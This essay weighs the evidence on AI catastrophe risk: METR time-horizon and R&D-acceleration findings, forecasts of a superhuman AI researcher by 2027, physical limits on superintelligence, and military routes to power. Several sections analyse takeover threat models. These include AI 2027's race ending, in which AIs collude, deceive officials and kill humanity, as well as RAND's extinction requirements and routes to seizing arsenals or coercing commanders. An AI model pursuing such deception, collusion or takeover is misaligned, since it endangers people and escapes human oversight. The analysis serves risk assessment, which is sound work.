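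Risk proponents have also misjudged AI progress, both overestimating and underestimating it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments that AI might handle eight-hour programming tasks by that August, but progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. A year later he was too cautious. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below the estimate that METR published in November.

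AI has kept improving, contrary to confident claims that it was about to stop, but many doom skeptics never made such claims. The median skeptic in the 2023 debate gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 but doubted the consequences that risk proponents predict, and no event has yet tested that doubt.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of AI progress. METR pays people with relevant expertise to do a large set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A simple curve of this kind is

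chance of success = h / (h + t)

where t is the time a skilled person needs and h is the horizon. If h is 27 hours, the model succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks, 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. The steepness of the real curve varies between models, but a long horizon at 50% always goes with a much shorter one at high reliability. The number also refers to the difficulty of the task for people. A model with a 27-hour horizon might finish such a task in an hour.

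On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon of any public model at up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it had been about an hour. They estimate that horizons now double every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. From 2019 the doubling time had averaged around seven months. The choice of trend makes a large difference:

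| Doubling time | November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3.6 months** | 27 hours | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| **7 months** | 27 hours | 89 hours | 290 hours |

At the faster rate, AI would succeed half the time at seven-week projects in late 2027, and at projects that take well over a working year in late 2028. At the slower rate, it would reach that success rate on seven-week projects in late 2028.

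Long horizons are hard to measure. METR (2026) acknowledged in February that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls guessing in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra then raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. METR measured 27 hours in November, which is closer to her first guess, but it had changed the tasks by then, so nobody can be certain which guess was better.

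Cotra also questions whether the measure will keep its meaning as tasks get longer. A one-hour debugging job can't usefully be divided among several workers, but a month-long project can, and a year-long one often consists of many shorter jobs. If long projects could always be fully divided, an AI that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the pieces. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. To the extent that it does work, the step from 100 to 200 hours is smaller than the step from one hour to two, and a steady doubling could understate what AI will soon be able to do.

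Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Whether progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends partly on the scale. This is a problem for claims that progress is exponential, and for claims that exponential progress has ended. It matters less for practical forecasts, such as when AI will be able to do a particular job.

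### Whether the gains spread to work that is hard to check

The measured acceleration in AI progress comes mostly from work that a computer can check. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a benchmark that models must complete without outside tools, though it had too little older data to be sure.

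METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and AI did much worse on some of them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The skeptic Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised. But Kinniment and her co-authors report that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. These results show a real gap, but they give skeptics no evidence that it is permanent.

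In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares benchmarks with the work people actually give to AI. Using new internal data from OpenAI and Google, he asks how long a task can be before AI's success rate drops below 80%. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he gets 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

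The largest of these ratios probably exaggerate the gap. METR's 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, so its horizon at 80% must be considerably shorter. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Critics have also told him that some of the requests may be impossible, and if a fifth of them were, even a perfect system would only just reach the 80% threshold. His data also don't cover Anthropic, which may be ahead and has not published anything comparable. Even so, a 33-fold difference is hard to explain away entirely, and it suggests that ordinary work contains obstacles that benchmarks leave out, such as vague instructions and missing information.

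### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The most relevant evidence on recursive self-improvement comes from inside AI companies. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic models' scores on the company's version of the ECI benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

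METR guessed that AI's own help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

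METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts of future models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. The benchmark comparison is public, but outsiders must rely largely on METR's judgment that AI caused the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to trust its judgment.

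Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed this threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might be about to meet the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

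If AI really is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each supplies half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms supply two-thirds, the factor is 2.5.
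2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't rise faster than before, labor must grow by the square of the acceleration. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, she puts this at four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing. She arrives at about ten times.

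In informal emoji polls at Anthropic, the speedup staff reported from AI reached 12x in October 2026. Cotra thinks this matches her result surprisingly well.

The first step may overstate how much faster algorithms must improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates have typically been too high. If algorithms supply nine-tenths of all progress, they need to improve only about 2.1 times as fast for the total to double, and the second step then calls for about 4.5 times as much labor. Kaplan's account therefore makes METR's estimate easier to believe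 without the 12-fold figure. It also strengthens the case for a software intelligence explosion, since it means that much of the recent progress did not need ever larger training runs. But Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and better algorithms may depend on enough of it for experiments.

### Doubts about researchers' own estimates

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with it. The tools in that trial are far out of date, and a follow-up with newer ones suggested a speed-up. METR considered the new estimate unreliable because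 many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

METR (2026) notes that surveys tend to report bigger productivity gains than experiments do, though the size of the exaggeration is hard to determine. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from the spring of 2026, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6 times.

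The blogger Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and later reconsidered. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) considers what would follow if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, a smaller speed-up than the polls reported. By his calculation, Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. The 98% figure follows if a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, because a sevenfold speed-up is then worth 49 times as many people. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model about ten months older. On the same assumption, this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

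That is good evidence against taking the polls literally. But it doesn't fully capture AI's total contribution, because it counts only what newer models add over GPT-5.2, which was already useful. Tadepalli himself expects the true speed-up to be higher than 1.3.

Tadepalli also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the computing power used for experiments. According to one published model, if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times faster with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so Tadepalli expects experiment compute and help from AI to be about equally important causes. Anthropic could make this testable by publishing how much computing power its experiments use.

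### Whether AI can choose the right experiments

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. Projections from these figures depend heavily on the shape of the trend. If the February share was 1%, adding another 25 percentage points every six months would bring it to 51% in February 2027. An S-shaped curve, which the spread of new technologies often follows, would bring it to about 92%. Neither projection allows for the possibility that Claude took over the easiest work first.

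Choosing which experiments to run was expected to be among the hardest parts of AI research to automate. *TasteVal*, published by Jaffe and Sherburn in October 2026, tested this with 24 experts and eight open-ended AI research tasks. The expert or the model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran them all, so differences in programming skill did not affect the results. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

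This bears on the compute objection, but eight tasks short enough for recruited experts can't represent the choice of a research program that may take a year to produce results. AI still trailed researchers on a different test of judgment, Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers chose the better proposal in each pair, and other researchers agree with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, when guessing would give 50%. Unlike an experiment, which has a result, TASTE measures agreement with people, who can be wrong. AI may therefore be better at doing research than at predicting which research people prefer.

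### Forecasts for 2027

On November 10, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, moved its forecasts to much earlier dates, mainly because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than lose it. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, had given only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

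From METR's figures, they estimate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They then use several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| **Extend the recent trend in research taste** | July or September 2027 |
| **Extend the speed-up that staff report** | Mid-2028 |
| **Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research** | Late 2027 |
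| **Extend the gain in research speed per point on the ECI** | July or December 2027 |
| **Keep only runs of their full model that match METR's estimate** | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, since nearly all of them depend on about a year of data and on Anthropic in particular. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates would shift together. The last row has a further weakness, because even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. A result that unlikely under the model could mean that its rare fast runs are right or that its structure is wrong, and discarding the slow runs doesn't reveal which. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the source of the error and reached no strong conclusion. They posted the update quickly because they thought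 it urgent, and asked readers to report mistakes.

Tadepalli's main reply is that a superhuman AI researcher would be excellent at AI research, but people who expect slow progress usually argue that other fields need data and experience that no amount of AI research can supply. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings do not address that argument. He also points to Google DeepMind, which many observers had written off in the spring and whose Gemini models have since caught up on public benchmarks. If AI's help were decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. Public releases are an unreliable guide to the gap because Anthropic and OpenAI keep stronger models to themselves, but one would not expect the gap to close if self-improvement had already given a company a lasting lead.

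Tom Davidson takes an explosion seriously in his growth models. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he now expects the full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. He argues that the recent speed-up rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, in which extra labor is almost useless without extra chips. Bottlenecks could still appear later. His argument assumes that only labor has grown faster than usual, which Tadepalli disputes. Even without lasting acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks people are not prepared to handle that.

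Some risk proponents also find the AI Futures forecast too confident. Mowshowitz sees a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and worries that people now expect superintelligence that year. Disagreement about dates is therefore fairly small among people who follow the evidence closely, and the record offers little support for skeptics who rule out a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

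None of these measurements involves an opponent trying to stop the AI. In research, a failed experiment uses some computing time and the AI can try again, so an AI that succeeds 80% of the time can be an excellent researcher. But in a secret attempt to seize power, one visible failure could lead people to shut the system down. If the plan had 20 steps and the AI had an independent 80% chance of success at each, it would complete all of them about 1% of the time. At 99% a step, it would succeed 82% of the time. Doom skeptics can accept nearly everything METR found and still think that AI is too unreliable for a takeover, provided they also expect it to remain so unreliable as it gets better at fixing its own weaknesses.

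## Whether superintelligence could get round physical limits

An AI that plans a takeover in secret may have to succeed on its first try, but people often learn how a new machine or medicine behaves only by testing it. The AI would also need power stations, chip factories and repairs, all of which currently depend on people. Some doom skeptics with a background in physics think these limits make the usual extinction stories implausible, even for an AI that thinks far better than any person.

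### What thought alone can't supply

In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would already be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. titotal replied in 2023 that three frames don't contain the necessary information. The central fact about gravity is that masses attract one another, and a webcam can't detect this between ordinary objects. Suppose two 100-gram apples fall side by side, with their centers 10 centimeters apart. Each apple accelerates toward the other at

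G × m / r² = (6.7 × 10⁻¹¹) × 0.1 / 0.1² ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s²

During a half-second fall, each apple moves sideways by less than the width of an atom. If one pixel covers a millimeter, that movement is about one 12-millionth of a pixel. The video fits many laws of motion, including one in which everything just accelerates downward. A cleverer viewer could list more of these laws and rank them by simplicity, but could not tell from the video which one is true.

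An AI that can read the internet doesn't have this problem, because it can look up the laws of physics. But it may still lack particular facts. titotal imagines an AI that chats with an employee for a week and then has to guess the employee's password, the name of a childhood cat. If a stranger named the cat before the family adopted it, the conversation provides almost no clue. A real attacker would look for an old photo with a caption, or ask, instead of guessing. But it would have to act to get the information, and somebody might notice.

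### The cost of exact calculation

Even with complete data, some calculations are too large for any computer. An example from titotal is the Schrödinger equation, which describes how the electrons in a material behave. Its solution, the wavefunction, has a value for every possible arrangement of all the electrons, because each electron affects all the others.

The most direct way to store a wavefunction is to divide each of the three directions of space into 10 points. One electron then has 10³ possible positions, and two electrons have 10³ × 10³ = 10⁶ possible arrangements. For N electrons, a computer has to store 10^(3N) values. With 27 electrons that is 10⁸¹, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, together have 28 electrons.

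Physicists therefore use approximations. titotal compares two ways to calculate a material's band gap, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have, which determines such things as the color of an LED. The cheaper method, LDA, treats the electrons as if they formed a uniform soup, and its cost grows with the cube of their number. The more accurate method, GW, has a cost that grows with the fourth power. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and the two methods differ only in how their costs grow, the times are:

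| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| **1,000** | 17 hours | 2 years |
| **10,000** | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, the best version of GW was still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. titotal concluded that no existing method could guarantee an error below 1% for an arbitrary new material. A superintelligence might find a better method, but there is some mathematical limit on how accurate an answer can be in a given time, and nobody knows where it is.

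### Whether approximations are good enough

Most practical tasks don't require an exact solution. An engineer can design a safe bridge without tracking its atoms. Wolfram argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that even systems too complicated to predict in full contain simpler features, which let a brain "jump ahead" without simulating every detail. The figure of 10⁸¹ also comes from one crude way of storing the wavefunction, so it doesn't show how hard it is to predict any particular property of salt. Better algorithms can greatly reduce computing time. Physicists have found versions of GW whose running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and on the assumptions behind the table, that would cut 19,000 years to about two.

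titotal expected machine learning to speed up such calculations without making them fundamentally more accurate, because the models learned from approximate results. Microsoft researchers have since got round this in one area. In 2025 they presented Skala, a model trained on the results of much more expensive calculations. For the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, it comes close to the accuracy of a typical experiment, at about the cost of a routine approximation. That is a real advance, though small molecules are easier than the solids in titotal's example.

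Biology offers a better test of how far design can replace trial and error. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery used an AI model to design antibodies against 52 target molecules and tested at most 20 designs for each. About 16% of the designs worked, compared with less than 0.1% for earlier computational methods. The model found at least one working antibody for half of the targets. If every design had had an independent 16% chance, 20 attempts would have succeeded for about 97% of the targets, since

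1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.97

The failures were therefore concentrated on certain targets, and more attempts with the same model might not have helped much with those. Since the model failed on half of the targets, a project that needed several such designs would probably be delayed by at least one of them.

Automated laboratories make it easier to run another round of experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory and lowered the cost of making a protein by 40%, using more than 36,000 reactions. A machine can run thousands of small reactions in parallel, but that doesn't shorten a test that has to follow a patient for five years.

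These results make it hard to argue that AI would need decades of laboratory work for every new technology. They support the narrower claim that a complicated and unfamiliar project rarely works the first time. That claim is enough to support titotal's point that a plotting AI would have to experiment and could give itself away. The AI is less likely to be caught if a company has asked it to run the laboratory and the dangerous experiments look like ordinary research.

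titotal applied the same reasoning to a plan that Yudkowsky had sketched, in which an AI orders custom proteins, has an unsuspecting person mix them, and uses the result to build microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. titotal divided the plan into five steps and asked whether an AI could carry out each one within the first few tries. Persuading the person looked easy. Designing the machines and making a weapon work on every human body, everywhere on Earth, did not. titotal put the chance that at least one step would defeat calculation above 99%.

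This is a good argument against that plan, but titotal accepted that there may be easier ones. A critic answered that anyone forecasting the actions of a smarter opponent should assume the widest possible range of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of. That is sensible advice for designing defenses, but it is a weaker reason to expect a takeover, because it would apply equally well if every possible plan were unworkable.

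### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might overcome the physical obstacles. In the "race" ending, one of two, the leading American company presses on although its safety team suspects that its AI is misaligned. By the end of 2027 a far more capable successor, Agent-5, is a trusted adviser to much of the US government. In 2028 it warns American officials about new Chinese weapons, while a Chinese AI gives similar warnings in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the work and people follow its instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories produce equipment for further factories. By the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month.

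In 2029 the two AI systems arrange a sham peace and hand over to a joint successor, Consensus-1. Its factories fill the zones and then large parts of the ocean. In 2030 it spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, decides that people are in the way, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Drones hunt down the survivors. Pinker opens his November essay by quoting this passage as an example of the forecasts he finds absurd.

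By mid-2030, then, machines must be able to mine and refine metals, generate electricity, make chips, move goods between continents, and repair the data centers and one another, all without people. If one essential industry still needs human crews, Consensus-1 might run down within a few years of killing them, unless it has stockpiled enough spare parts to last until machines can do the crews' work.

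Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, doubts that this could happen so fast. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) accepts that superintelligence is possible and could be misaligned, but objects that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science and only "two or three vague paragraphs" on the killing. Kaveh thinks these scenarios treat the physical world like a chessboard, on which the smarter player is sure to win even if nobody can predict the moves. Kaveh argues that hauling enough material around the globe for a machine civilization would take a long time, and that somebody would detect the preparations for an attack on the whole world.

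The race ending would require enormous quantities of material. Solar panels weigh roughly 10 kilograms per square meter, so covering a million square kilometers, around a third of North America's Great Plains, would take about 10 billion tonnes of them. That is close to what all the world's cargo ships carry in a year, and the scenario allows about three months for the expansion across prairies and icecaps.

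But machines could do without people long before they had covered the prairies, so the fact that they can't take that step doesn't tell us when people would become dispensable. The objection about detection also applies mainly to the final attack, because the factories in this story are built openly. Investors pay for them, governments waive the rules, and well-paid workers help to build them.

### How fast machines could build machines

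Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to *AI 2027* give several reasons to expect a fast build-up. In the Second World War, countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks, and the scenario assumes that a million superintelligent managers could direct such a conversion about five times as fast. The notes also estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant produces more than its own weight in cars each year, since it probably weighs well under a million tons and makes about 750,000 two-ton cars. If factories run by superintelligence could make robots and machinery as quickly, Kokotajlo and Lifland think a robot economy might reproduce itself in less than a year, though they stress that they are very uncertain.

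The comparison leaves out the mines, steelworks and parts suppliers behind the plant, which would have to double too. If the plant weighed one million tons and they weighed nine million, the whole system would need 6.7 years to produce its own weight at 1.5 million tons a year. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Damon Binder addresses this problem with input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. He estimates that an economy with free labor would double about once a year, even under conservative assumptions, and he doesn't consider raw materials a hard barrier.

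A robot economy that started at 1% of the size of today's human economy would need nearly seven years to match it, even if it doubled every year. In the scenario, this takes less time because the robot economy takes over existing factories and buys from people what it can't yet make.

Robots are scarce at the moment. In Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap*, the Chinese government's target for the end of 2026 is the capacity to deploy humanoid robots by the tens of thousands. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They then ask what would happen if demand became almost unlimited at the end of 2027:

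| Humanoid robots per year by the end of 2030 | Their judgment |
|---|---|
| **1.5 to 3 million** | Clearly achievable |
| **5 to 10 million** | Plausible if parts makers expand aggressively |
| **More than 15 million** | Would need unusually good luck |

*AI 2027* reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year, two years earlier. The comparison isn't exact, because the scenario doesn't specify what its robots look like. The world already makes about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots a year, the wheeled ones mostly vacuum cleaners. If the scenario means machines that can do most manual work, production would have to grow much faster. Denain and Rivière expect about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, and output would have to double every two months to reach 12 million within a year. But a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more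 than two years in the West, and converting a car plant in the United States takes six to ten months.

The supply of parts is another limit. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, called reducers, at its joints, and the current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think a strong rise in demand could increase reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. They assume ordinary human managers and mostly leave out robots that help build other robots, so their figures are not an upper limit for superintelligence. Better management could shorten many of these delays, but a new production line would still need equipment that somebody has to make first.

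Even the scenario's figures imply a fairly small robot workforce. If output starts at 12 million a year at the end of 2028 and doubles annually, the factories will add about 32 million robots by mid-2030, fewer than one for every 100 human workers in the world today. A machine economy might need far fewer workers, because robots can work day and night and it doesn't have to feed or house billions of people, but nobody has shown how few would be enough.

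AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, so the remaining shortage would be of robots rather than the skill to operate them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI progress from those that slow automation, such as the time needed to build factories. AI might therefore become superintelligent on existing chips years before it could run an industrial economy by itself.

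Kaveh's case is much stronger against 2030 than against "probably ever". If the machines had only a tenth of the capacity they needed in mid-2030, yearly doubling would close the gap in a little over three years. A skeptic who relies on physical limits beyond 2030 has to show that growth will remain slow, or that people will use the extra years to stop it.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research organization, examined whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse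 of civilization as extinction.

RAND published the result, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. The team considered three kinds of catastrophe:

| Catastrophe | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear war** | The team found no plausible way | People live too far apart, and there are too few warheads |
| **Engineered pandemic** | The team could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive the first wave |
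| **Deliberate overheating of the planet** | Yes, in principle | An AI would have to hide a huge industrial effort |

*Extinction of the human species* explains that extinction would require a catastrophe to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. Vermeer calculates that a disease killing 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, while a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To leave fewer than 3,000, an attacker could miss no more than about one person in 2.7 million.

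The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. It would need the last because it would still have to kill the survivors after society had collapsed. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes a halt to AI development but supports safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for pandemics.

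According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls overheating "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of the skeptical hypothesis, though it remains unclear what AI would contribute. Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but the report is more cautious about disease. It also warns that an attacker could combine several methods, and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. The report shows that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but it doesn't estimate the probability that AI will do it. It considered only methods that three people could analyze with existing science.

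### Why control is easier than extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about AI, objected that RAND had examined extinction when it should have examined takeover. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population of nine million. The group adds that once an AI had lasting control, it could take its time and cause extinction by any method it chose.

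The percentage makes conquest look too easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb more cities, and Germany then needed troops and local officials to run the occupation. A commenter also pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited itself to ways of killing everyone, so an argument about control doesn't refute its findings. The distinction is still correct, and it affects each of RAND's four requirements:

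| Needed for extinction, according to RAND | Needed for a takeover? |
|---|---|
| **The aim of killing everyone** | No. The aim of keeping control is enough |
| **Control over key physical systems** | Partly. People who run those systems could obey the AI |
| **Winning people's help and avoiding detection** | Probably, until resistance is hopeless |
| **Surviving without human maintenance** | No, as long as people keep working |

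*AI 2027* also has a gap between people losing control and dying. In the race ending, they probably lose their last chance of controlling the future around December 2027, before the special economic zones exist, and they die two and a half years later. Most of the physical obstacles arise between those dates. If the robot factories took 20 years instead of two, people might live much longer, but they would not necessarily regain control.

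An AI that needed human workers would be easier to resist than one that didn't, because people could refuse to run its power stations or repair its chips. But they would have to know something was wrong and act together, and the AI would try to prevent both. It might pay some people well and have them force the rest to work, as human rulers have often done.

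## Whether AI could gain military and political power

Workers can refuse to keep an AI's machines running only if nobody forces them to, so a takeover also depends on who controls soldiers and weapons. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the AI policy institute GovAI, doubts that recent incidents with AI agents are early signs of a rogue AI overthrowing governments by force, though he thinks they deserve serious concern. He also worries that dramatic takeover stories will lead policymakers to dismiss the more immediate dangers of badly controlled military AI.

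### Three routes to hard power

Steckler argues that an AI would have to want hard power and be able to defeat or deter armies, and that people would have to be careless enough to give it the means. He grants the desire for the sake of argument and describes three routes, which an AI could combine:

| Route | How it might work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Take over existing arsenals** | AI seizes equipment, most likely drones and other systems that the military has already let it run | Most equipment has human crews and no internet connection |
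| **Build a new arsenal** | AI runs its own factories, seizes automated ones, or persuades people to make weapons | Building takes time, and people become more alert to the danger |
| **Win over or coerce those in command** | AI persuades or threatens leaders until they order their forces to stand down, or controls a weapon that nobody dares to challenge | Subordinates have to obey |

The second route depends on how fast machines can build machines, while Steckler's experience is most useful for judging the first. The US military has over two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, and thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces. People generally operate and guard this equipment and keep it off the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could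 have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

For AI to command such a force directly, the military would have to replace much of it with weapons that don't yet exist. Most of today's "AI-enabled" drones have human pilots and use narrow AI, and a person still has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. The military is also slow to give up old equipment. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, until 2019.

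This is a strong objection to a takeover by hacking. But a crew that no AI can hack still gets its orders, fuel and targets from somewhere else. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets with help from Maven, a targeting system made by the company Palantir. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites an intelligence official's figures on what AI has done for targeting. Image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and the addition of Claude raised it to 5,000. If one officer at a time checked 5,000 targets around the clock, each target would get

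86,400 seconds / 5,000 ≈ 17 seconds

With a hundred officers always on duty, an officer could spend nearly half an hour on each target. Human approval can be a real check or a formality, depending on how many people do it.

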